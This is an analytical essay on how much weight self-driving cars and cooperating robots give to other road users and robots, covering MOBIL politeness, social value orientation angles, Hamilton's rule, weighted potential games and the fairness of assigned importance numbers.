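MOBIL's separate safety rule forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than a fixed limit, typically 4 m/s², which takes about 14 km/h off a car's speed every second. No gain to the car can override this limit, and the politeness factor p only affects lane changes that the rule allows. A driver with p = 0 therefore can't force an emergency stop, but can still make someone brake at 3.9 m/s² to gain just over 0.2 m/s² of acceleration.

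With p = 1 and no threshold, a car would change lanes exactly when doing so raised the total acceleration of the three vehicles. The usual values are well below 1, but they are settings for simulated traffic and are weak evidence of what drivers owe one another. MOBIL uses acceleration just after the change, so a follower who loses 1.4 m/s² for half a second counts the same as one who loses it for five seconds. A politeness factor of 0.5 is therefore not equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on lost time.

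### Weights written as angles

Psychologists measure social value orientation by asking people to choose between ways of dividing rewards between themselves and someone else. If we plot a person's own reward on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, the orientation is the direction in which the person would most like to move. The formula is

utility = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other's reward

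For any angle from 0 up to, but not including, 90 degrees, we can divide by cos(angle) without changing which option is best. This gives

own reward + tan(angle) × other's reward

The weight on others is therefore the tangent of the angle. It is 0 at 0 degrees (selfish) and 1 at 45 degrees (equal weight, which psychologists call *prosocial*). It grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees (wholly altruistic). At −45 degrees the weight is −1, which describes a competitive person who counts another's loss as a gain.

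The table shows the weighted totals for the merge example at several angles. The three options delay the car by 0, 3 and 7 seconds, and the other driver by 5, 1 and 0 seconds.

| Angle | Weight on others | Cut in | Larger gap | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Cut in |
| 26.6° | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | Cut in |
| 45° | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | Larger gap |
| 60° | 1.73 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 7 | Larger gap |
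| 80° | 5.67 | 28.4 | 8.7 | 7 | Wait |

If w is the weight, cutting in and taking the larger gap tie when 5w = 3 + w, so w = 0.75, or about 37 degrees. Taking the larger gap and waiting tie when 3 + w = 7, so w = 4, or about 76 degrees. The car cuts in below the first angle, waits above the second and takes the larger gap in between. If a designer applied the top of the usual politeness range, 0.5, to seconds, the car would cut in.

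The size of a weight can be hard to judge when it is given as an angle. Going from 0 to 45 degrees raises the weight from 0 to 1, while going from 80 to 85 degrees raises it from 5.7 to 11.4. At exactly 90 degrees, the car's own costs disappear from the formula, so a seven-second wait and a seven-minute wait get the same score, and the car has no incentive to reach its destination.

### What recorded merges show about human drivers

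In laboratory research cited by Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, about 40% of people are individualistic, with angles near 0 degrees, and about 50% are prosocial. Schwarting and colleagues wanted to know whether a driver's orientation could be read from how the driver moves, and whether knowing it would help a self-driving car predict what the driver will do next.

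They used 92 merges from recordings of congested traffic on US Highway 101 and learned from the recordings what drivers value for themselves. Their program then predicted each driver's path under many possible angles by solving for a Nash equilibrium. It chose the angle whose predicted path best matched the real one and updated that estimate as the merge went on. The table gives the average squared error in predicted position, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles.

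| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other vehicles as moving obstacles | 1.0 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

Estimating the angle reduced the error by about 25% compared with the baseline. The reduction was about 20% compared with the selfish game, which is a fairer comparison because the drivers react to each other in both models. Some of that 20% may come from having an extra number to adjust.

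It is also unclear what the angle measures. In one of the recorded merges, the driver in the main lane looked selfish at first, more prosocial a few seconds later while dropping back to open a gap, and selfish again after the other car had merged. A personality trait would not normally change twice in one merge. The driver may have been briefly considerate, or may just have wanted to avoid a collision. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) treats selfishness and aggressiveness as separate characteristics for a related reason. A selfish driver need not be aggressive, although the two often go together.

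Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the drivers they merged among (P < 0.002). The same person merges at one junction and lets others in at the next, so at least part of an estimated angle probably reflects the situation.

This evidence shows how people drive, but it doesn't establish how a car ought to drive. In the researchers' simulation of a left turn, two selfish oncoming cars kept going and a third, altruistic one slowed down, so the self-driving car turned in front of the third. That was the safe time to turn, but it delayed the one driver who was willing to accept a delay. The car needs an angle of its own to set how much that driver's delay should count, because its estimate of the driver's angle doesn't determine this.

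### Giving the car its own angle

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Several researchers have put social value orientation into the reward, so that the angle determines how the car itself treats others. They mainly found that neither complete selfishness nor complete altruism works best, but how much this result shows depends on how each researcher designed the reward.

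In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a highway with four automated cars, 20 human-driven ones, and another vehicle trying to merge. No vehicle could stop, so a merging vehicle that found no gap hit the barrier at the end of the ramp. The researchers trained automated cars at many angles from 0 to 90 degrees. The angle that gave the fewest crashes and failed merges, weighted equally, was between the two extremes.

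They then ran 2,000 new test episodes at that angle. A human-driven vehicle failed to merge in 74.4% of episodes when only one of the automated cars was altruistic, and in 12.2% when all four were. In one episode, an automated car slowed and changed lanes to open a gap for the other vehicle, then changed lanes again to pass slower traffic after that vehicle had merged.

These results are less general than they look. The researchers designed the scenario so that a safe merge required all the automated cars to cooperate, which made selfishness almost certain to do badly. Complete altruism didn't score best either, even though the measure ignored the automated cars' own delay. A likely reason is that a completely altruistic car, at 90 degrees, gets no reward for its own speed or smoothness, and so gets little direct reward for learning to drive well. If so, the result reflects how the cars were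 trained and doesn't show that passengers' time deserves any particular weight.

The conversion from angles to weights can also go wrong. Toghi and colleagues' simulated humans change lanes by MOBIL, with the sine of the angle as the politeness factor. A "purely altruistic" human, at 90 degrees, therefore has a politeness factor of 1, which gives other drivers' costs only the same weight as his or her own. Under the usual formula, the weight at that angle would be unlimited.

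In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) trained a single car to join a two-lane highway from a ramp and tested it in 100 merges at each of three angles. A conflict here means at least one vehicle had to brake hard.

| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| Merges less than 10 s from hitting the vehicle ahead | 0% | 3% | 9% |
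| Merges less than 10 s from being hit from behind | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The middle angle, 45 degrees, had the fewest conflicts, but the counts are small. If 45 and 90 degrees were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 7 would turn up about one time in six. The test covered only three angles, so it's also unclear whether 30 or 60 degrees would have done better.

The altruistic car merged fastest because of how the reward is divided. The others' part penalises the car for joining more slowly than the vehicle behind it. The penalty for joining faster than the vehicle ahead is in the car's own part, which has no effect at the altruistic setting of 90 degrees. The car therefore protected the driver behind but came up too fast on the driver in front. Four of its seven conflicts involved hard braking by the car itself.

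Poots describes 45 degrees as weighting all parties evenly, but whether it does depends on the units. In his formula, each extra metre per second of the car's own speed adds 1/13 of a point, while each metre per second by which the car is slower than the vehicle behind subtracts 8/13. At 45 degrees, the car therefore weights the speed difference eight times as heavily as its own speed. That may well be sensible, since the speed difference can cause a crash. But two planners with the same angle can treat people quite differently, so a judge can't tell from the angle alone how much weight a planner gives to other drivers.

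With pedestrians, the angle mostly affected who went first. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) simulated a car and one pedestrian on a straight road. They trained cars at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees with two learning methods and tested them in two sets of 1,000 episodes, the second with a pedestrian who crossed without noticing the car. No car hit the pedestrian at any angle, and cars with higher angles kept further away. In one example, the car at 0 degrees sped up to pass before the pedestrian, while the car at 80 degrees slowed down early to let the pedestrian cross.

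The selfish car avoided collisions because the penalty for hitting someone was part of its own reward, which makes selfishness look safer than the word suggests. At the other end of the scale, at exactly 90 degrees, the penalty would disappear along with the rest of the car's own reward. Poots avoids this problem by keeping the crash penalty outside the part of the formula that the angle affects, much as MOBIL keeps its safety rule separate from politeness.

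Crosato and colleagues also found that a high angle doesn't guarantee considerate driving. When they trained the cars directly with a realistic simulated pedestrian, all of them drove aggressively, even those with angles close to 90 degrees. The pedestrian tended to hold back, so the cars never learned that braking would earn them a reward. The researchers fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of the training. An outside judge would miss this problem by checking only the reward formula, and so also has to watch how the car drives.

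The other road users in all three experiments were simulated, so the experiments show how an angle changes a car's behaviour towards a model of a person. Real people may react differently.

### Swapping places at an intersection

In *Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences*, Buckman, Pierson and colleagues apply the angle to a queue of vehicles at an intersection. A central computer first orders the vehicles by arrival. It then swaps two neighbouring vehicles only if the swap raises the utility of both, where each vehicle's utility includes a weight on the other's costs.

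Suppose the first vehicle would wait 2 seconds and the second 6, and that a swap would change these waits to 4 and 3. The swap costs the first vehicle 2 seconds and saves the second 3. The first vehicle accepts the swap if 3 × tan(angle) is greater than 2, so the angle must be above about 34 degrees. A selfish vehicle would refuse, although the swap saves a second overall.

In the simulations, vehicles waited an average of 5.25 seconds when they went in order of arrival. With swaps, the average fell to 4.94 seconds when every vehicle was selfish, 4.43 with a mixture of orientations, and 4.07 when every vehicle was prosocial, which is 22% less than in order of arrival.

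Buckman and colleagues call a swap fair if both parties benefit, but in the example the first vehicle counts as benefiting even though it waits twice as long. Amartya Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) helps explain the problem by distinguishing *sympathy*, where another person's good fortune makes you better off, from *commitment*, where you help even though it leaves you worse off. A driver who gives up a place out of commitment still loses two seconds. And if the computer only assumes that a human driver is prosocial, the driver has not agreed to the swap.

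Vehicles with equal angles also benefited unequally. The computer has no information about which way a human driver will turn, so it has to reserve the whole intersection for that driver, while an automated car needs only its own path. Letting the automated car go first therefore often saves more time in total. Even when every vehicle was prosocial, the swaps tended to favour automated cars, and some human drivers waited longer than they would have in order of arrival. A utilitarian could accept this because the average wait is shorter, but an egalitarian would object that human drivers lose their places because the system can't tell where they intend to go.

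### Equal weight, less or more

Experiments can show the effects of a given weight, but which weight to choose is a moral question. The simplest answer is to give everyone's costs equal weight. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's. On this view, it makes no difference whether a person is in the self-driving car.

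Self-interest can also support equal weight. John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that we can judge a social arrangement by asking how we would choose if we had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Someone who expects to be the passenger in half of all merges and the other driver in the rest would lose an average of 2.5 seconds per merge if cars cut in, 2 seconds if they took the larger gap, and 3.5 if they waited. Even a selfish person would therefore choose the larger gap, which is also the best option under equal weight. But this argument works only for people who spend time in both positions. A pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi gains nothing from its pushy driving, so the argument for fully counting that pedestrian's costs has to be moral.

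Weighing people equally means that a vehicle's delay counts for more when it carries more people. If the car in the merge example had two passengers, the larger gap would cost them 6 seconds in total and the driver 1, or 7 altogether. Cutting in would cost only 5 and would become the impartial choice. An empty car's delay may still cost the operator money or keep the next customer waiting, so suppose that each second matters a fifth as much as a passenger's. The totals are then 5 for cutting in, 1.6 for the larger gap and 1.4 for waiting, so the car waits. The weight on other drivers' costs is still 1, but the car's own delay matters less.

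Others think that people may give their own interests some priority. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler defended such a permission, which he called an *agent-centred prerogative*. Under it, each person may count their own losses and gains at some multiple M of everybody else's, or equivalently give others a weight of 1/M. Compared with taking the larger gap, cutting in saves the passenger 3 seconds and delays the other driver by an extra 4, so it is permissible if M is greater than 4/3.

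Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that such a permission allows too much. It is meant to excuse people from making large sacrifices for others, but as stated it also lets them *harm* others for a gain smaller than the harm. This objection is particularly strong for driving, because a car that cuts in causes a delay rather than just failing to prevent one. A defender could limit the permission to decisions about whether to help. A car might then decline to stop and let someone out of a side road, but would have to give full weight to any delay it caused. The planner would need a baseline to distinguish causing a delay from failing to prevent one.

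Scheffler's idea is also hard to apply to machines because he thought people deserve this freedom as individuals with lives and projects of their own. A delivery robot has neither, so any priority would have to come from the person it serves. Passengers can't pass on a permission they don't have, even if a company says it owes them loyalty, as a lawyer does a client. If it would be wrong for me to cut in when I'm driving, I can't make it right by paying a company to do it for me. David Luban argued in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that a lawyer's one-sided loyalty is only as justified as the adversary system behind it. The driver in the next lane has nobody to argue for them, whereas in court the other side has a lawyer too and a judge decides between them.

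A duty to passengers still gives a company a reason not to waste their time, and to get them safely to where they asked to go. It also counts against very high weights. In the merge example, a car with a weight above 4 would wait, delaying its passenger 4 seconds more than taking the larger gap would, to save the other driver 1 second. Very few people would expect that much courtesy from a human driver.

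Contractualists reach much the same answer by comparing complaints. If the car cuts in, the driver can complain of losing 4 seconds more than with the larger gap, while the passenger can complain of losing only 3 seconds if the car takes the larger gap instead. If the car waits, the passenger can complain of losing 4 seconds more than with the larger gap, while the driver's complaint about the larger gap is only 1 second. The larger gap is therefore the option with the weakest complaint against it. With one person on each side, comparing complaints always agrees with adding up the losses, so utilitarians and contractualists can both accept a weight of 1.

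The best argument for a weight above 1 is that the vehicle creates the danger. In "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972), George Fletcher argued that people should be liable for harm when they impose risks on others that exceed the risks others impose on them. Two cars of similar size endanger each other about equally, but a car endangers a pedestrian far more than the pedestrian endangers the people in the car. This imbalance affects delay as well as injury. When Crosato and colleagues' selfish car sped up, it saved time only because it could have killed the pedestrian, who therefore had a reason to wait. A higher weight for people on foot is a reasonable way to offset this advantage, but Fletcher's argument doesn't determine whether it should be 1.5 or 5.

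Weighting each person's time equally seems the most defensible starting point for delays between drivers. Designers don't have to explain why one person's minute matters more than another's, and most road users will at some time both delay others and be delayed by them. Designers who give other drivers' time less weight have to answer Kagan's objection, while those who give it a very high weight have to explain that choice to their vehicles' passengers.

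### Whether to copy human drivers

A designer might hope to avoid the moral question by measuring how much weight human drivers give to others and copying it. A car that drives like a human is easier to predict, because other road users know roughly what to expect from human drivers. Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as predictable driving, and argue that a car has to be as human-like as possible to achieve it.

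But human drivers don't share a single weight. Suppose half of them give others' costs a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 1. In the merge example, half would cut in and half would take the larger gap. Cars with the average weight of 0.5 would cut in every time, twice as often as the human drivers. A designer could instead give each car a weight drawn at random from the human range. Whether a car cut in on a particular driver would then be a matter of luck, and it is hard to see how the company would justify that to the driver.

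Drivers are more competitive when merging, so a car that copied people's behaviour in each situation would be too. Schwarting and colleagues mention this as an example of the human-like behaviour that their method makes possible, but in the same paper they suggest that a designer of a cooperative car may want to make it prosocial. These two suggestions can conflict, and data about human drivers can't settle which to follow.

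A weight fitted to a driver's behaviour may not reflect the driver's intentions. Taguiam, Pacson and Palmiano (2019) estimated politeness factors for drivers in the Philippines. Earlier researchers had taken a positive value to mean altruism and a negative one to mean malice, but Taguiam and colleagues found that drivers with negative values did not always have bad intentions. A planner that copied a negative value would behave maliciously anyway, because the formula would count other drivers' losses as benefits. In the first MOBIL example, where the new follower loses 1.4 m/s², a politeness factor of −0.2 lowers the gain the car needs to −0.2 × 1.4 + 0.2 = −0.08, so the car would change lanes even at a slight loss to itself.

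People also drive in ways they wouldn't defend, and no designer should reproduce the bias that researchers found among drivers in Portland. Human drivers sometimes have excuses for other lapses, such as tiredness or a moment's inattention, but those excuses don't apply to a company that had time to choose its software.

Data about human driving is still useful for predicting how people will react, and for checking that a car with a given weight won't surprise them. An equal weight seems unlikely to surprise them, at least when the car is merging. Sun and colleagues found that recorded drivers left larger gaps than a selfish model predicted, so a car that passes up a tight gap for a larger one would not seem unusual.

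## When a robot should accept a loss for another robot or a person

Robots that share a warehouse or a search area don't have to match the habits of human drivers, so their designers can decide how much weight each robot gives the others based on how much each task matters. One group of roboticists takes the formula for this from *Hamilton's rule*, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives.

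### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in the 1960s that a tendency to help others at a cost to oneself spreads through a population when

relatedness × benefit to the other > cost to the helper

In Hamilton's rule, relatedness measures shared genes, and benefit and cost are both counted in offspring. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a lioness who can feed her sister's starving cub. Feeding it saves one cub, so the benefit is 1. It also takes food from her own healthy cub, whose lower chance of survival is equivalent to losing 0.25 of a cub, so the cost is 0.25. With a relatedness of 0.5, relatedness times benefit is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than the cost, so natural selection favours feeding the cub.

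Biologists have used robots to study Hamilton's rule. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten tiny robots that pushed tokens to a wall. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots and earned a point for all ten, including those that had not helped. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that, over many simulated generations, unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens and related robots evolved to push large ones. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) likewise found in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* that altruism among simulated foraging robots depended on relatedness, benefit and cost.

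These experiments show which behaviour spreads under selection, but not how anyone ought to behave. A designer who uses the rule to control robots therefore needs a separate reason for it. The biological version would be of little use anyway, because robots that run identical software are in effect clones, so each would have a relatedness of 1 to every other, however much their tasks differed in importance.

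Butler and Egerstedt replace offspring with *productivity*, the rate at which a robot gets closer to its goal, and redefine relatedness as a ratio:

relatedness = importance of the other robot's task ÷ importance of one's own

The designer sets the importance numbers, and the ratio of the other party's importance to the robot's own can be greater than 1, unlike biological relatedness. A robot with an unimportant task may therefore have to give up a great deal for a small gain to another, whereas a lioness never gains by giving up more than her sister receives.

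### Which robot makes the detour

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, robot A with importance 1 and robot B with importance 3. If neither takes a detour, they have to edge past each other slowly.

| | Cost to the robot that makes the detour | Benefit to the other | Relatedness × benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the detour | 4 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 > 4, so A yields |
| B makes the detour | 2 | 4 | ⅓ × 4 = 1.33 | 1.33 < 2, so B does not |

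In the terms of the previous section, A gives B's costs a weight of 3, and B gives A's costs a weight of one third. With equal weights, B would yield instead, because A's detour costs 2 more than it gains, while B's gains 2 more than it costs. Only the importance numbers make A yield, so the designer needs a good reason for choosing them.

Butler and Egerstedt simulated a similar meeting between two robots that had to swap places. Each robot headed for its goal, and a rule pushed the two apart whenever they came close. Robots that considered only their own progress could get stuck face to face. With the altruism condition added, two equally important robots got past each other. When one robot was less important than the other, it backed away from its goal to make room, then took the longer way round.

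In this simulation, the formula measures the cost to a robot as a change in its speed towards its goal, but the benefit to the other robot as a change in that robot's acceleration towards its goal. These quantities have different units, so the result depends on whether the designer works in seconds or minutes. Butler and Egerstedt call this mismatch "somewhat problematic". Their general method removes it by measuring both effects in terms of acceleration. The method still counts only the immediate effect of a movement, and they leave planning ahead for later work.

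They also ran the general method with eight robots. One had an importance of 1,000,000, another had 1,000, and the other six had 1 each. The others moved out of the most important robot's way, and some moved away from their own goals to do so. If a designer applied the same ratio to delays, a robot of importance 1 would accept a delay of more than 11 days to save the most important robot one second. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a similar case, a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Unlike the monster, which enjoys what it gets, the robot has priority only because somebody assigned it a high number.

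### Why the ratios give a team one goal

The main argument for using ratios is mathematical. Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, consider robots that explore a dangerous area, each with a *value* that plays the part of importance. A robot's utility, U, rises with the information it gathers and falls with the danger it faces and with any overlap between its search and the others'. With two robots, A chooses its path to maximise

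A's score = U_A + (value of B ÷ value of A) × U_B

Multiplying both sides by the value of A gives

value of A × A's score = value of A × U_A + value of B × U_B

The right-hand side is the sum of both robots' utilities, each multiplied by that robot's value. Multiplying B's score by the value of B gives the same sum. Both robots are therefore maximising the same total, although each measures it on a different scale. The same steps work for any number of robots. Game theorists call a game with this structure a *weighted potential game*.

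The corridor example illustrates the proof. A's detour changes A's score by −4 + 3 × 2 = 2 and the shared total by 1 × (−4) + 3 × 2 = 2. B's detour would change B's score by −2 + 4/3 = −2/3 and the shared total by 3 × (−2) + 1 × 4 = −2. The change in the total is three times the change in B's score because B's value is 3. Any movement that improves either robot's score also improves the total.

Most other pairs of weights don't have this property. If A and B each gave the other's loss a weight of 3, A would yield because B's weighted loss, 3 × 2 = 6, is more than A's own loss of 4. B would also yield, because A's weighted loss, 3 × 4 = 12, is more than B's own loss of 2. Both would make a detour when one was enough. Even with the right ratios, two robots that decide at the same time can both yield, because each assumes that the other will keep to its current path. The convergence proof therefore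 has the robots choose in turn, and each announces its new path before the next one decides.

### When a settled plan is the best plan

If the robots take turns improving their paths, the shared total never falls, and they eventually approach a Nash equilibrium, where no robot can improve the plan alone. The team might still do better if two robots changed their paths together. Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor with a wet floor on one side. The table shows an invented team score for each combination of paths.

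| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 keeps left | 10 | 0 |
| Robot 1 keeps right | 0 | 6 |

If both keep right, the score is 6. A robot that switches alone will cause a standoff and reduce the score to 0, so both stay on the right, although they would do better if both moved to the left.

Butler and colleagues rule this out with a condition called *joint strict concavity*. If each combination of paths is a point in a landscape and the shared total is its height, the landscape must be a single rounded hill without a flat top. More precisely, the total for a weighted average of any two different plans must be higher than the same weighted average of their totals. The total must also change smoothly, and the set of allowed plans must include every weighted average of two allowed plans. Under these conditions, every equilibrium is the best possible plan for the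 team. It is also *Pareto-optimal*, which means no other plan would make one robot better off without making another worse off.

If the total is concave only in each robot's own path, the proof guarantees only an equilibrium, which could be like keeping right in the corridor. Butler and colleagues don't show that their exploration model meets the stronger condition, and it probably doesn't. A hazard in the middle of a robot's route often leaves a good path on either side and a bad one between them, so the total has two peaks. The proof also assumes that each robot finds its exact best path, but the planner only approximates it. The robots' plan may still be good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the best.

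### Simulated and physical teams

In the simulations, four robots explored an area with two known hazards. In one setting, two robots were valued at 40 and the other two at 15. The altruistic planner sent the lower-value robots closer to the hazards when this helped the team and kept the higher-value ones away. Butler and colleagues observe that altruism changed which robots took the risks, rather than simply making the team more cautious.

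The experiments compared the altruistic planner with a selfish one, using 50 trials for each of five combinations of settings. Both explored about equally well. The most consistent difference was that altruistic robots stayed further apart, so they duplicated less of each other's work. Risk weighted by value was also lower with the altruistic planner when the robots had high or mixed values. That result is less impressive than it sounds, since reducing danger to valuable robots is part of what the altruistic formula rewards.

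The formula also counts a robot's value twice in the penalty for danger. Each robot's utility subtracts its value times its risk, and the shared total then multiplies that utility by the value again. Information gathered by a robot of value 40 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as information gathered by one of value 15, but the same danger to the first robot counts about 7.1 times as much as it would to the second. Someone who saw only the settings 40 and 15 would underestimate how strongly the planner protects the more valuable robots.

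Butler and colleagues also ran the planner on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a robotics testbed, with separate software to prevent collisions. The robots replanned as they explored the arena, which shows that the method runs fast enough for real machines, but not that altruistic robots do better than selfish ones outside simulation.

### Lending robots to another team

The same rule can decide whether a team should give up a robot. In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a robot moves only if the receiving team's gain, multiplied by the ratio of its mission's importance to that of the other team's mission, exceeds the loss to the team it leaves. Suppose team A's mission has importance 1 and the team would lose 5 points by giving up a robot, while team B's mission has importance 2 and the team would gain 3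 points. The robot moves, because 2 × 3 is more than 5. Another robot that would add 2 points to team B but take 6 from team A stays, because 2 × 2 is less than 6.

These exchanges provably stop at the best possible allocation when all robots are identical and each extra one adds no more than the last. The proof fails when robots have different abilities. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers teams that need both robots that detect fires and robots that put them out. It proves that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Exhaustive search took 35 seconds with 18 robots, but with 21 it had not finished its first decision after an hour. A neural network trained on smaller solved cases made five decisions for the same 21 robots in 0.3 seconds.

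The network isn't guaranteed to find a good allocation, and neither is Hamilton's rule when several robots move at once. Two teams might each send a robot to the same fire because each transfer looks worthwhile by itself, even though one robot would be enough. The rule also leaves out travel costs, which Karam and colleagues include in a separate part of the calculation.

The tests used 15 physical robots in four regions, with a computer model of the fires, and compared the network with teams that never exchanged members. From five different starting positions, the network brought the fires under control every time, while the fixed teams did so twice. The fixed teams failed in the other three cases because one region had started without any robot that could put out a fire. In the two cases where they succeeded, they finished slightly sooner than the network (36.0 seconds against 36.3, and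 44.9 against 52.6) because their robots didn't have to travel between regions. These results are good evidence that teams should sometimes exchange robots, but they provide little evidence about whether Hamilton's rule is a better way to arrange the exchange than, say, an auction.

### Who loses when a robot loses

The shared total is a form of *weighted utilitarianism*, which multiplies some parties' utilities by larger numbers than others'. Ordinary utilitarians would object to weighting people this way because they count everyone's well-being equally. The objection doesn't apply to a robot that has no well-being. Its "utility" is a score for how well it is doing its job, and the multiplier represents how much that job matters to somebody.

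Suppose a minute's delay costs robot A's owner $1 and robot B's owner $3. If the planner measures delays in minutes, an importance ratio of 3 accounts for this difference. But if the designer has already expressed the costs and benefits in dollars, the weights should be equal, or the planner will count B's higher value twice.

Sending the cheap robots towards the hazards does not wrong them, because a robot gives up nothing that matters to it. The word "altruism" can therefore be misleading here. The operator sacrifices one asset to protect another, much as a chess player gives up a pawn to save a queen. Equality between robots has no moral importance in itself, although equality matters a great deal when people share a risk.

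If the robots belong to different companies, A's owner loses 4 when A makes its detour so that B's owner can gain 2, which counts as 6 on B's importance scale. If both owners measure their losses in dollars, there is no reason to accept an importance ratio of 3 just because B's owner asks for it. The owners could agree on a payment for each detour, or on a neutral rule that treats their robots alike in the long run. A single owner would need neither arrangement.

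### Importance numbers for passengers and customers

The same formula can produce unfair results when the importance numbers apply to people. Suppose robots A and B are driverless taxis with one passenger each, and the numbers in the corridor example are seconds. The company has given B's passenger an importance of 3 for buying a premium subscription. Under the formula, A yields, so its passenger loses 4 seconds and B's gains 2. If B yielded instead, its passenger would lose 2 seconds and A's would gain 4. Because of the importance numbers, the passengers lose 2 seconds in total when they could have saved 2, and the same customer loses every time this happens.

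The proof still holds here, and the result is still Pareto-optimal, because any other plan would make the premium passenger worse off. Pareto-optimality is a very weak test of fairness, since a plan in which one passenger always waits can pass it.

A contractualist would say that A's passenger could reasonably reject the company's rule, because that passenger loses 4 seconds under it, while the premium passenger would lose only 2 under a rule that made neither taxi yield. The company might reply that customers chose their subscriptions, as airline passengers choose to pay for priority boarding. That is reasonable if A's passenger knew about the arrangement and got a lower fare in return, but it doesn't apply to a cyclist or the driver of another car, who never agreed to the company's terms.

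There are better reasons to use a large importance number. If B carries three passengers and A carries one, a ratio of 3 gives each person equal weight. If B is taking a patient to hospital, delaying it does more harm than delaying a commuter. But it is clearer to include that extra harm in the benefit than in the importance number, because other people can then question how bad the delay would be. An unexplained "3" could represent three passengers, an emergency or a subscription, and the planner would treat them alike.

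Importance numbers are even less suitable for weighing danger to people. If a designer reused Butler and colleagues' exploration formula for the two taxis, the ratio of 3 would apply twice, so the planner would weigh the premium passenger's risk nine times as heavily as the other passenger's.

### Machines that might matter for their own sake

Some philosophers think that a machine could matter in itself, not only to its owner. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015) that an artificial being with the same morally relevant psychological features as a human would deserve the same moral consideration. If such a machine could suffer, its suffering would count even if the machine was cheap to replace. In reply to this line of thought, Joanna Bryson argued in "Patiency Is Not a Virtue" (2018) that people choose what machines to build,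 and that the most ethical choice is not to build any that we would have duties towards.

Neither view gives much reason to worry about the robots in these experiments. A program that lowers a score when a wheeled robot approaches a hazard is not evidence that the robot minds being in danger. But the dispute limits the earlier argument about cheap robots, because that argument works only for machines with no well-being of their own.

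### A robot that protects a person

Losing a robot is usually a small harm to its owner compared with an injury to a person. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues Blum and Liu built a robot that would put itself in danger to protect someone. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts with a robot and a human both heading towards a hole. The robot simulates each of its possible actions and scores the danger to itself and the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

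| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. In the table, the robot moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is better for the human than a fall.

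Hamilton's rule would often give the same answer as Winfield's. Compared with standing still, bumping into the human raises the robot's danger score by 4 and lowers the human's by 6, so Hamilton's rule favors it if the human's weight is above two thirds. The two rules give different answers when the human gains little. Suppose the robot could lower the human's danger from 1 to 0 by driving into the hole. Winfield's rule would require it to do so, but Hamilton's would require it only if the human's weight was more than 10. If every danger score is a whole number from 0 to 10, a weight above 10 makes the robot put the human first in every case, as Winfield's rule does.

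Comparing the losses in money is more realistic. If losing the robot would cost $10,000 and the designer values a statistical life at $13.7 million, the robot should sacrifice itself if that lowers a person's chance of dying by more than about 1 in 1,370. A rule that always puts the human first would require the robot to sacrifice itself to prevent a one-in-a-billion risk, even if it were carrying medicine that someone else needed. This rule does avoid putting a price on a life. But some danger threshold is necessary in practice, because almost anything a robot does near people changes their risk slightly. Winfield and colleagues' robot, for instance, moved to intercept only when its simulation predicted imminent danger.

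### Two people and one robot

The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots and an imaginary hole. One robot, A, used simulation software running on a nearby laptop. Every half-second, the software compared about 30 possible actions by simulating the next ten seconds. Another robot, H, stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole. In every run, A left its route and moved in front of H, and H swerved away from both A and the hole.

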